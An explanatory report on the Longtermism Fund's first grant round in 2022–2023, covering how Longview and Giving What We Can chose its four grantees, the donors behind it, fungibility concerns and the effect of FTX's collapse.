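# The Longtermism Fund's first grant round, 2022–2023

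## What was the Longtermism Fund, and how did it choose its grants?

The Longtermism Fund took donations from anyone and gave the money to organisations working to make disasters less likely, especially engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the loss of control over artificial intelligence. Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy launched it on 11 August 2022. That December, it announced its first grants, totalling $175,000 to four organisations. It changed its name to the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023 and stopped accepting new donations in 2026.

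Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Its defenders argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be far more of them, and that what we do now can affect their lives. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, made this case to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The fund opened five days before the book's American release, which Giving What We Can's *August Newsletter 2022* (2022) dates to 16 August.

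In the launch post, *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) said they expected the book to help bring longtermism into the mainstream, and they wanted to give new readers a way to act on it. They thought that changing careers would be the best contribution for many people, but that donating was the easiest. In the best case, they thought the fund could follow a path similar to that of GiveWell, which recommends charities mostly in global health and was by then moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

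In a pooled fund, many donors combine their money and specialists choose which charities receive it. Giving What We Can's *Why we recommend using expert-led charitable funds* (2022) compares this to an actively managed investment fund. The specialists can ask an organisation how much it needs and when, and then follow what it does with the money, which a person giving a small sum alone can hardly do. Most of the funds that Giving What We Can recommended charged no fee. The argument for using them depends on the claim that the best charity can be at least ten times better than a typical one in the same area, and therefore on trust that the specialists can tell the best from the typical.

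### Who did what

The idea for the fund came from Giving What We Can, which promotes giving to effective charities and runs a donation platform. Townsend (2023) writes in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* that the organisation saw a gap for donors who wanted to back larger, more easily understood projects. It asked Longview to choose the grants, he says, because of Longview's reputation and their shared goals for the fund. Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, was also the first-named author of the launch post.

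From then on, Giving What We Can took the donations and wrote the public reports, while Longview Philanthropy did the research and picked the recipients. In November 2023, Giving What We Can stopped writing the reports so that it could judge the fund more impartially. Longview now describes the grants as its own recommendations "with input from" Giving What We Can's research team. The report on the first round omits this input.

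Longview, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advised major donors, as it still does. By July 2022, according to the reference entry *Longview Philanthropy*, it had received $15 million from the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was the largest funder of work on these risks. On the Longtermism Fund's launch day, the researcher Nuño Sempere remarked that none of the listed fund managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity. Townsend replied that outside experts, including those at Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, would heavily inform the grants in such areas.

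### What the fund could support

The fund's scope covered work that reduces existential and global catastrophic risks, and work that promotes, improves or puts into practice longtermist ideas. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, and an existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

The fund applied two tests in addition to its scope. The first was legibility, meaning how easily a donor without specialist knowledge can follow the case for a grant. The fund looked for organisations whose cost-effectiveness most donors interested in longtermism would understand. The second was whether an organisation would benefit from having many donors. Townsend and colleagues gave the example of a group that promotes longtermist ideas to the public, which may do better if many individuals fund it than if one foundation does.

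The launch post joined the tests with "and/or", so an organisation could qualify on either one. This made the filter loose, because most established research institutes with a clear mission would pass on legibility alone. The post's examples of likely grantees were of that kind: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Council on Strategic Risks and the Center for Human-Compatible AI were among the four grantees the fund announced in December. A later version of the fund's page, Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, presents both tests as preferences added to Longview's general criteria, but also states that grantees must have a case that a range of donors will understand.

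### From longlist to grant

Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the report on the first round, describes a two-step process for choosing grants. Longview did most of the selecting in the first step, when it evaluated funding opportunities for all the donors it served, which took its team thousands of hours a year. It then chose among the results according to the fund's scope.

Longview Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking Principles* describes that general work more fully. Staff start by mapping fields to find neglected problems where quick progress is possible and a solution would matter enormously. The in-house team and a network of experts then supply a longlist of projects, and staff investigate the most promising in two stages. In the first stage, they ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, what would happen if Longview recommended nothing, how competent the key people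 are, why the grant might fail and what harm it could do. In the second, they resolve any remaining questions, set the budget and write down concrete predictions. Longview then recommends the grant if at least two team members consider it exceptional.

This is the organisation's own description, written with wealthy clients in mind. Townsend had access to some of the internal papers in 2023 and found that the process mostly ran as described. According to the evaluation, Longview's staff ranked opportunities in a rough, informal order and funded from the top, while considering whether to save the money for later or pass an opportunity to another funder. They used no single measure of benefit and no fixed threshold. Longview argued that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and that keeping a formal measure up to date would take time away from finding and checking grants. Townsend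 was eventually persuaded. The evidence is weakest on rejections. Townsend saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so it is hard to know how strict the filtering was.

In the last stage, which was the fund's own, Longview picked opportunities that fitted the fund's scope. In the first round, it deliberately spread the money across AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Giving What We Can said this was because even expert grantmakers did not know which of these risks an additional dollar would reduce most. If one cause proved persistently better than the others, the fund would probably stop spreading its money this way. The size of each grant depended on how much the fund had collected and on what the recipients needed overall. Giving What We Can explained on the fund's page that in some cases Longview would be judging other funders' evaluations rather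 than doing its own.

Organisations could not apply to the fund. At the launch, Townsend told a commenter that this was the policy for the time being and that the fund would review it within a year. A project therefore had to reach Longview through its staff, its contacts or another funder.

According to the launch post, the fund would make grants about once a quarter. Two days later, replying to a question about write-ups, Townsend promised a report with each quarterly payout, adding "likely bi-annually" in brackets. By December 2022 the plan was a report roughly every six months. Since each report announced a round of grants, this halved the intended pace of grants. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023), the second report, appeared in August 2023 with an apology for being two months late. Giving What We Can attributed this partly to delays in paying out the grants.

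### The older fund next door

Donors who cared about the long-run future could already give to a public fund, the Long-Term Future Fund. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body within effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible), and was the most popular longtermist option among Giving What We Can's members. Townsend and colleagues praised it and distinguished it from the Longtermism Fund by audience. The Long-Term Future Fund suited people who knew the field well. It made small and medium grants to individuals and young projects, and intentionally did not require its grants to be understandable to the wider public. Townsend and colleagues expected newer donors to prefer supporting larger organisations and reading a fuller explanation of each grant.

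The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023, *April 2023*). The Longtermism Fund made one grant round in those sixteen months, worth about a seventieth as much.

The two funds' average grants were similar in size, about $37,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund and $44,000 for the Longtermism Fund, but they went to different kinds of recipients. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast on AI risk, $22,000 to support blog readers' meetups, and $71,000 for one person to spend six months on American regulation of prediction markets. It also gave a researcher $31,500 to top up a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, while the Longtermism Fund gave the center itself $70,000 for students, researchers and infrastructure. There were exceptions, such as $316,000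 for a training programme for AI safety researchers, but *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, EA Funds' notice of the Long-Term Future Fund's closure, describes small, early-stage, hard-to-fund projects as that fund's speciality.

The Long-Term Future Fund also differed in letting anyone apply. It received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022. Over the whole period, its managers accepted 37% of applications, or half of those that passed a first screening. They rated applications numerically against a funding bar, whereas Longview relied on its informal ranking.

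### Did legibility cost anything?

On launch day, Sempere objected in the comments under the post that asking for legible grants, though it might help longtermist giving to grow, would mean "screening-off some opportunities". Sempere's intuition was that the best opportunities might not be legible enough to qualify. If so, the fund's criteria would exclude the best uses of its donors' money.

Two people from the neighbouring fund replied. Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated grants for the Long-Term Future Fund and comments as Linch, thought the drawback was smaller than it looked, because a skilled grantmaker who came across a great but illegible project could forward it to someone else. Sempere called this a good point. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds, commenting as calebp, had taken part in some of the decisions that led to the launch and was glad of an option "less weird" than the Long-Term Future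 Fund. Parikh added that excellent illegible projects already had good sources of money in the Long-Term Future Fund and FTX's regranting programme, which let chosen individuals recommend grants, but admitted to probably being biased on this point.

Neither reply disputes Sempere's intuition about where the best opportunities lie. Both hold that a legibility bar at one fund does little damage as long as other funders are willing to support the projects it excludes. Other funders were willing in August 2022, but this soon changed. On 10 November the Future Fund's team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported. At the end of the year the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar because less money was available. Bergal and colleagues estimated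 that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. By the time the Longtermism Fund announced its first round on 20 December, one of Parikh's two alternative routes to funding was no longer available and the other was becoming more restrictive.

In reply, Townsend was inclined to agree that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might do more good per dollar than the new fund's typical grant, though this was hard to judge before the new fund had made any. But Townsend argued that some organisations would prefer money from a fund with many donors, in which case legibility might make a grant more useful. Zhang found this the most exciting argument for the fund. Townsend also looked through the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund and concluded that much of their spending already went to work that ordinary donors could follow, so the new fund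 would have plenty to support. On this view, the fund would increase total funding, and individuals would cover a larger share of the legible work. How far that holds depends on how the large funders respond.

In November 2023 Townsend withdrew the concession, made the day after the launch. A footnote to Townsend's evaluation quotes the remark and attributes it to a much shallower knowledge of the two funds, without giving further reasons. Since the evaluation found no justifiable way to rank the funds by the value of an extra dollar, Townsend seems to have moved from leaning towards the Long-Term Future Fund to having no view. The evaluation came from the organisation that had initiated the Longtermism Fund and written its launch copy, a conflict of interest declared on the evaluation's first page. On the point Sempere had actually raised, the evaluation concedes that under a legibility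 requirement "illegible but impactful options may not be considered", and that the fund is not an ideal fit for donors who expect those options to be more cost-effective.

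## Who received the first grants, how much, and why?

Giving What We Can announced the four grants on 20 December 2022, with a short comment from Longview on each. It later listed the grants under the focus areas shown below.

| Recipient | Focus area | Amount | Share | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | AI | $70,000 | 40% | Graduate students, affiliated researchers and infrastructure |
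| SecureBio | Biosecurity and pandemics | $60,000 | 34% | Research scientists, an air sanitisation trial and a policy unit |
| Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team | Longtermist ideas | $30,000 | 17% | Researchers, fellows and research support |
| Council on Strategic Risks, nuclear weapons policy work | Nuclear security | $15,000 | 9% | Policy development, advocacy and fellowships |

At the launch, Townsend and colleagues had named four likely recipients. Two of them, CHAI and the Council, received a combined $85,000, just under half of the total. The other two, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI, received nothing in this round. Giving What We Can did not explain why the biosecurity money went to SecureBio rather than Johns Hopkins.

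### Why the fund split the money

Giving What We Can argued for spreading the grants mainly by citing uncertainty about which risk the next dollar would reduce most. That uncertainty alone is not a reason to split the money. If an expert cannot tell whether $175,000 would do more against pandemics or nuclear war, giving it all to either is as good a bet as dividing it. Splitting is better when each extra dollar given to a cause achieves less than the last, but $175,000 was too little to have that effect in fields where single grants ran into the millions. A donor might still prefer to split to avoid having backed only the wrong cause.

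Giving What We Can's other reasons fit the decision better. It wanted the first round to represent how the fund might divide its money in future, and it saw a benefit in showing donors a range of approaches. This was a sensible aim for a four-month-old fund seeking donors who were new to the field, but it was different from getting the most out of each dollar. The first round was a fair guide to the next, in August 2023, when AI received 59% of the money, biosecurity 32% and nuclear security 9%, while the category that had included Rethink Priorities received nothing.

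Giving What We Can said the fund might drop this approach if "a persistent and notable difference" in cost-effectiveness appeared between causes, but did not say how large or long-lasting the difference would have to be. Without a common measure of benefit, Longview would have had to judge informally whether a difference met that description.

In its comments, Longview explains why it chose each recipient but not why it chose each amount. It cites a track record or a focus on extreme risks, then lists what the money would pay for. It doesn't mention how much money any recipient already had, or what the recipient would have to drop without the grant.

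### The lack of follow-up

When Giving What We Can posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a donor thanked it for its openness and hoped to see deeper reasoning and the grants' results the following year. There seems to be no published follow-up on these four grants. Longview Philanthropy's 2024 report gives updates on eight grants from 2023, but none from the first round. Information about the funded work therefore comes from the recipients' own accounts, their tax filings and larger funders' databases. These sources show what the organisations did afterwards, but not which parts the fund paid for.

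### Center for Human-Compatible AI

CHAI is a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. One of its approaches is value learning, in which a system works out people's preferences instead of following a goal its designers fixed in advance. In 2022 CHAI was also training students and talking to policymakers and companies about safe AI.

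Longview recommended the grant because of CHAI's record of training and supporting alignment researchers and building the academic field. The money is for graduate students and researchers, in keeping with that record.

CHAI already had a much larger funder for the same purposes. Open Philanthropy supported its launch in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. It made a second five-year grant in January 2021, of $11,955,246, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The second grant, which was partly meant to expand student training, averaged about $2.4 million a year. The Longtermism Fund's $70,000 equalled about eleven days of that funding.

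In February 2022 Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,126,160 for computing equipment at CHAI and a part-time administrator to run it, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups. Longview did not give flexibility as a reason for funding CHAI, though a small, flexible grant can sometimes cover costs that a large earmarked one cannot.

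CHAI continued to receive outside support after the fund's grant. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes a two-year grant of $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, the amount had risen to $1,050,000 by May 2025, which suggests the internships were still going. The large 2021 grant was due to run out around the beginning of 2026.

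### SecureBio

SecureBio formed in 2022 under Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who invented CRISPR-based gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population because offspring inherit them more often than they would by chance. Longview cited SecureBio's "intense focus on the most extreme biological risks" and its record of developing promising ways to tackle them. Because SecureBio was less than a year old when the fund chose it, that record must have come largely from Esvelt and the MIT research group.

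The work had three strands, which staff described to the donor adviser SoGive in January 2024, as SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio* records:

- **Delay:** software that lets companies selling synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, so that it takes longer for anyone to build a pathogen.
- **Detect:** sequencing the genetic material in wastewater to spot a new pathogen while it is still spreading unnoticed.
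- **Defend:** far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air and may be safe to use in occupied rooms.

The air sanitisation trial that Longview mentioned was presumably a trial of far-UVC, and it did not take place as planned. SecureBio's 2023 tax filing, which Cause IQ's *Securebio* summarises, describes a year of expert workshops on far-UVC safety that led to a major paper. SecureBio also designed a clinical study, but ended the project after deciding that it lacked the resources to run the study. Staff still listed far-UVC among the organisation's research when they spoke to SoGive.

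*Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* (Görlitz, Justen and colleagues, including Esvelt, 2023) reviewed what was known about the effects on skin and eyes, and called for high-dose, long-term exposure trials to establish safe levels. SecureBio gave up its own study in the same year that its researchers argued for more trials. A grant of $60,000, divided among three purposes, could hardly have paid for a clinical trial, though it may have helped with the design or with scientists' salaries.

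It is less clear what happened to the policy unit. SecureBio did do policy work later. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan wrote to the US standards agency NIST to recommend rigorous testing of AI models before release, customer identity checks and guidelines for AI tools that design biological materials. In its review of 2025, SecureBio reports a national security briefing and presentations to officials working on export controls and AI standards. But in January 2024 staff told SoGive that they would probably manage the next stage of their AI work without a policy scientist. In *SecureBio*, a recommendation to donors, Founders Pledge also said it hoped the organisation would do more policy advocacy.

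The fund's $60,000 grant was small beside SecureBio's other income. In November 2022, a month before the fund's announcement, Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,420,937 for SecureBio over three years. SecureBio took in $4.3 million in 2023 and spent $2.9 million, so the fund's grant equaled about 2% of its spending that year. Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, a list compiled from tax filings, includes a 2023 grant of $60,000 from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, part of the group of charities that then housed Giving What We Can. This is almost certainly the fund's payment, and it was the second smallest of the six grants listed for that year.

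SecureBio has since grown a great deal, partly through work that the fund's grant did not cover. At the request of AI companies, it started testing what their models could do in biology. By January 2024 this work cost $700,000 every six months, and SecureBio had money for it only until March or April. The programme survived, and in 2026 Donoughe handed over the leadership of the AI group to the virologist Jasper Götting in a farewell post, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. In the same post, Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, writes that all the leading AI companies work with the group.

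The detection work also grew. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a $4 million grant for the whole organisation in November 2024, alongside a separate $3.43 million grant for detection. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave the detection group $17.2 million, nearly 290 times the Longtermism Fund's grant. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, the aim is to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three. Because SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, it stresses that its AI and detection groups have separate leaders and budgets.

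### Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford started in 2018. Its General Longtermism Team studied broad strategic questions, such as whether and how much people trying to improve the long-run future should invest in new causes. Longview based the grant on the organisation's record of research that helped others make decisions, and on the promise of its research on existential risks. That record covers all of Rethink Priorities' work, across several causes, so it is weaker evidence about this team.

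The team changed course almost as soon as the fund was due to pay the grant. It began drafting new plans in February 2023 and carrying them out in March, according to its strategy for April to October (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Under its new name, the Existential Security Team, it would find ideas for new projects and recruit founders to run them. A couple of months later it narrowed its focus to AI, because growing public concern seemed to have made progress there easier. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* lists the governance of AI laboratories and US policy as the team's main interests.

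Ben Snodin, who led the Existential Security Team, reported modest results in *Incubating AI x-risk projects*. The team had four full-time members and, with colleagues, spent about two and a half person-years on this work between April and December 2023. They started with about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four and found one founding team, which was to begin a project in January 2024 preparing university students for careers in US policy. Snodin's team also ran an AI advocacy project itself. He estimated very roughly that five full-time staff could launch two projects a year.

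By then the team had decided to stop looking for outside founders by default. Funding was harder to find than the team had expected, and funders were sceptical of this kind of work. AI projects also needed founders with specialist knowledge, and Snodin thought there were fewer strong candidates than the team had hoped. These were low-confidence personal views, and the team had completed only one full search for founders.

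Snodin does not say what the Longtermism Fund's money paid for. The $30,000 grant was less than half of the roughly $65,000 the team set aside to start the one new project, and it would probably have covered only part of one researcher's annual pay. The fund had chosen the team for its research, so the change of plan also makes it unclear how much of the money went to the kind of work Longview described.

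Rethink Priorities later stopped listing an existential security team. The team's former members now work under another name, and the organisation works on AI and existential risk partly through its Worldview Investigations Team and partly by supporting outside projects. It also sponsors a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Wildeford is chief advisory executive. Rethink Priorities announced that Davis had become its sole chief executive, leading more than 60 staff. After the organisation's 2025 results, Davis appealed for more flexible funding to let it work at the scale and speed it wanted.

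### The Council on Strategic Risks

The Council on Strategic Risks is a security policy organisation in Washington. Its nuclear programme looked for weapons and policies especially likely to turn a crisis into nuclear war, such as nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and tried to persuade decision-makers to change them. Longview praised the council's concrete proposals and strong networks among US and international security officials. The council's board, for example, included Rose Gottemoeller, the former chief US negotiator of the New START arms control treaty with Russia, and Daniel Poneman, a former US deputy secretary of energy.

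This was the smallest of the four grants in dollars and, as far as the accounts allow a comparison, relative to the recipient's size. ProPublica's *Council On Strategic Risks*, which draws on tax filings, lists the Council's 2022 income as $4.95 million and its spending as $3.32 million. In 2023, when the fund was due to pay the $15,000, the Council spent $5.27 million, so the grant would have covered about one day of the whole organisation's spending. The grant was a larger share of the nuclear programme's own budget, but how much larger is unknown because the filings do not separate the programme from the Council's other work.

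Grantable's *The Council on Strategic Risks* lists two grants from the MacArthur Foundation, totaling $600,000 across 2022 and 2023, but it leaves out much of the Council's income. The grants it lists from 2020 to 2025 total $2.4 million, about half of what the Council received in contributions in 2022 alone.

The Council ran a surplus every year from 2018 to 2022, but in 2023 it ran a deficit of $1.5 million, which left it with net assets of $4.1 million. It was still receiving grants in 2025. These accounts don't record how it used its first grant of $15,000, but Longview evidently still thought well of it. In 2024 the fund gave the Council another $210,000. No other grantee from the original four had received a second grant by the end of that year.

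## Who gave the money, and did it change what was funded?

The $175,000 in the first round came from 295 donors, whom Giving What We Can thanked at the end of its report. In August 2023, it thanked 598 donors in the same way. By 2025, the fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), and the figures for that year come from *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025).

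| Period | Donors | Amount given | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to December 2022 | 295 | Just over $175,000 | About $590 |
| Launch to August 2023 | 598 | Over $750,000 | About $1,250 |
| 2025, up to mid-November at the latest | 2,171 | $1.5 million | About $690 |

The August 2023 figures include the first 295 donors. Between the two reports, the fund gained 303 donors and about $575,000, or about $1,900 per new donor if no earlier donors gave again. Some probably did, and a few large gifts could also have raised the average.

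These averages don't show what a typical donor gave. If 294 people had given $100 each in 2022 and one had given $145,600, the average would still have been about $590. One argument for the fund was that some organisations would benefit from having many small donors, and that argument is weaker if a handful of people supplied most of the money. Neither Giving What We Can nor Longview seems to have published a median, a range or the size of the largest gift. The only hint about the largest gifts is that by 2025 Longview was encouraging anyone giving more than $100,000 to get in touch about its private funds instead.

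The figure of 2,171 is also hard to reconcile with the closing notice of 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* gives the total for the fund's whole life as only "more than 2,000 donors". If 2,171 people gave in 2025 alone, the lifetime total should be noticeably higher, since some of the 598 early donors must have stopped giving. Longview may have rounded down. Or 2,171 may be everyone who had ever given, in which case fewer people gave in 2025 and their average gift was larger than $690. Either way, the fund stayed far smaller than GiveWell, the model its founders had in mind. At the launch, Townsend and colleagues pointed out that GiveWell had attracted over a hundred thousand donors.

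### The Risks and Resilience Fund

One of the fund's largest donors was the Risks and Resilience Fund, which Giving What We Can created in November 2023 for people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks without choosing between specialist funds. The Risks and Resilience Fund split its money equally between the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists transfers to the Emerging Challenges Fund from this source totalling about $449,000, £119,000 and €32,000 in 2025. The dollar transfer in July was $325,000, while those in October and December were about $25,000 and $27,000. The much larger July transfer suggests one or a few large gifts.

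It is unclear whether Longview's $1.5 million for 2025 includes this money. Longview published the figure on 19 November, so it cannot include the December transfers. The earlier transfers were worth roughly $600,000 at that year's exchange rates. If Longview counted them, two-fifths of the $1.5 million came through Giving What We Can's fund, and the other donors gave about $415 each on average. If it did not, the Emerging Challenges Fund took in about $2.1 million. The donor count is also unclear, because Longview could have counted the Risks and Resilience Fund as one donor, as hundreds or not at all.

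### How a donation can end up paying for something else

When a grant replaces money that another funder would have given, its real effect is to free that funder's money for other uses. The extent to which this happens is called fungibility. In the launch post, Townsend and colleagues said they expected major funders would often respond to the fund's grants by giving less to the same organisations.

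Suppose a large funder had been planning to give SecureBio $500,000 in the same year that the fund gave it $60,000. The $500,000 figure is invented.

| The large funder's response | Its grant | SecureBio's total | Freed for other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives what it had planned | $500,000 | $560,000 | $0 |
| Gives $30,000 less | $470,000 | $530,000 | $30,000 |
| Gives $60,000 less | $440,000 | $500,000 | $60,000 |

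If the large funder gives SecureBio $60,000 less, SecureBio is no better off, and the fund's donors have in effect paid for whatever the funder does next with the money. If the funder's next project does 80% as much good per dollar as SecureBio, the donors lose a fifth of their impact. They lose all of it if they think that project is worthless or if the money sits unspent.

Open Philanthropy had set its five-year grant to CHAI in 2021 and recommended its three-year grant to SecureBio in November 2022, before the fund announced anything. Unless it already knew of the fund's plans, it could not have cut its giving in response until those grants came up for renewal. In the short run, the fund's money therefore probably added to what the two organisations had.

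The Council on Strategic Risks is a more likely case of displacement, because its other funder was Longview, which also advised the public fund. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* records that Longview committed $1.6 million to the Council in early 2022 for nuclear policy work, including a fellowship. Longview gave the same reasons for that grant as for the fund's $15,000 grant in December. The fund's grant added less than 1% to what Longview had already committed for much the same work, so Longview could plausibly have found the $15,000 elsewhere.

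### The founders' replies

Townsend and colleagues gave five reasons not to worry much about fungibility. The most direct was that freeing other funders' money is a good thing, though they warned that donors who did not share the values of Open Philanthropy or of Longview's other work might not want to give. They accepted the objection but denied that it did any harm, which is reasonable for a donor who trusts those funders. But the fund's main selling point was that donors could follow the case for each grant, and they might not be able to do that for whatever the freed money paid for. On its later page for the fund, Giving What We Can suggested checking Open Philanthropy's grants for shared values, and noted that many of Longview's recommendations were not public.

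They also expected the problem to shrink. As the fund grew, it might build the capacity to do its own grantmaking and find opportunities that nobody else would have funded. The fund later moved some way towards this. In the second round, Longview justified a biosecurity grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative partly by saying that the organisation had no other money for the project. It justified a grant to a Harvard epidemiology centre by saying that the centre's usual funders would rarely pay for administrators. In its 2024 report, Longview described the fund's aim as finding gaps that other donors "cannot or will not fill". But the fund still relied on Longview's general team, and Longview closed it in 2026 because running a public fund well took too much time and attention.

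The coordination argument was that many organisations would rather be funded by a large pool of individual donors than by a single foundation. If individuals supported those organisations, foundations could concentrate on niche work that suited them better. According to Townsend, a reviewer from Open Philanthropy agreed that some organisations would prefer the fund's money. The best example came in 2024, when the fund supported European civil society groups that were helping to draft rules for AI and needed to be credibly independent of any one interest. Longview did not make this argument for any of the first four grants.

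Even in the European case, the independence was limited. Many people gave the money, but Longview decided where it went, and the biggest funder in the field covered most of Longview's costs. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* records four grants for those costs totalling about $4 million, and Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records another of almost $16 million.

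Another reply was that plenty of good work still lacked money. Townsend and colleagues pointed out that the Future Fund had accepted only 4% of the applications in its 2022 open call. If the Longtermism Fund increased the total amount available, funders could lower their bar and support more projects.

The 4% funding rate exaggerates how much good work was going unfunded. The Future Fund (2022) reported funding 69 of more than 1,700 applications, but said proposals squarely within its priorities did much better. Its first reviewers thought only 20% of applications deserved fairly close consideration, and it funded 18% of those. That leaves about 280 serious proposals among the more than 1,600 that received no grant.

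The Future Fund was also not short of money when it turned them down. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that it had planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. A funder with that much money rejects a proposal because it doubts the proposal, so another $60,000 would hardly change its mind. The reply also depends on the assumption that the Longtermism Fund's donors would not otherwise have given to similar work. A donor who switched from the Long-Term Future Fund added nothing to the total, and Giving What We Can did not publish how many did.

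The remaining reply was that a fund lets individuals coordinate through expert grantmakers. This is a good argument for using a fund instead of picking charities on one's own. It is relevant to fungibility only if the grantmakers know what other funders are planning and act on it, which Giving What We Can later tried to check.

### What the collapse of FTX changed

In August 2022, Townsend and colleagues wrote of "the large amount of funding currently available". By the start of September, the FTX Future Fund had awarded $160 million, about 900 times the value of the Longtermism Fund's entire first round. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November. According to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*, the collapse spread panic among charities that had received or were seeking its founder's money.

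Longview was heavily exposed to the Future Fund, which had awarded it $15 million to make grants for nuclear weapons policy, research into global priorities and other longtermist work. The Future Fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, was also one of Longview's advisers. It isn't clear how much of the $15 million Longview had received or spent by November.

The effect on Longview's plans was clearest in its nuclear programme. Early in 2022 Longview expected to make grants of up to about $10 million, and more if it found strong enough opportunities. In December it added a note to the announcement saying the amount was "now to be determined as we seek new funders for this work". The note does not mention FTX, but the timing makes the connection likely. The Council's $15,000 therefore looks a little less replaceable, since Longview was choosing the grant just as the money for its nuclear work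 had become uncertain.

At least three of the first four recipients had also been expecting money from the Future Fund, which had approved $1.2 million for SecureBio to hire key staff, $700,000 for Rethink Priorities' work on the long-term future, and $400,000 for the Council on Strategic Risks' work on biological threats. It had also approved $700,000 for Giving What We Can itself. In mid-November Kahn reported that the status of all the Future Fund's grants was unclear, and it is not known how much the four organisations received. The Longtermism Fund's $60,000 grant to SecureBio would have replaced a twentieth of its Future Fund award. Open Philanthropy's $1.4 million grant to SecureBio, recommended the same month, was large enough to replace the whole award, but it is not known whether that was its purpose.

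Open Philanthropy was also becoming more cautious. According to its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it paused most new longtermist grantmaking while honouring existing commitments. It made exceptions for urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet its standard, especially small ones, and for grants that would spare its core grantees a damaging disruption. It also invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money and worked on biosecurity, AI risk or building the longtermist community, but promised only to judge them as it would any others.

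This strengthened the founders' case in one respect. When large funders had more money than projects they liked, freeing some of it might achieve very little. Once money was scarce, every dollar freed could go to a project that would otherwise have missed out, and a funder that had paused its grants was less likely to have been about to fund the same work. The first round was therefore probably less fungible than Townsend and colleagues had expected in August. Giving What We Can did not discuss any of this in its December report, but by August 2023 it was asking donors to help "solve funding constraints".

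### Giving What We Can's evaluation

The fullest nominally outside look at these questions was Townsend's evaluation of November 2023, but it was not really independent. It was part of a project in which Giving What We Can assessed the grantmakers it relied on. Giving What We Can had started the fund and, like Longview, belonged to the legal entity Effective Ventures. It gave up its role in the fund partway through the evaluation, and Townsend admitted that it had then been slow to settle exactly what it was evaluating.

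Giving What We Can spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation it assessed, and much of that went to planning, internal discussion and correspondence. Townsend saw almost all of Longview's reasoning for several of the fund's grants, but for the rest he saw only what Longview had told donors, which usually left out some considerations. He also had partial or full access to the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations. Some of the files had key points anonymised. Neither Townsend nor his main collaborator, Sjir Hoeijmakers, had deep expertise across the field.

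Townsend looked at Longview's other grants because of fungibility. If a donation to the fund partly freed money for Longview's other work, the quality of that work mattered to the fund's donors too.

Townsend viewed Longview favourably. He was surprised by how wide its network of advisers was and how often they took part in decisions. He examined one of the fund's grants in some depth. Another funder had referred the project to Longview, and for confidential reasons the fund was best placed to pay for it. Longview consulted two well-qualified independent advisers, checked references and made later funding depend on the first year's results. Townsend found no serious gap in the reasoning, but the subject was technical and he had to take most of the key premises on trust.

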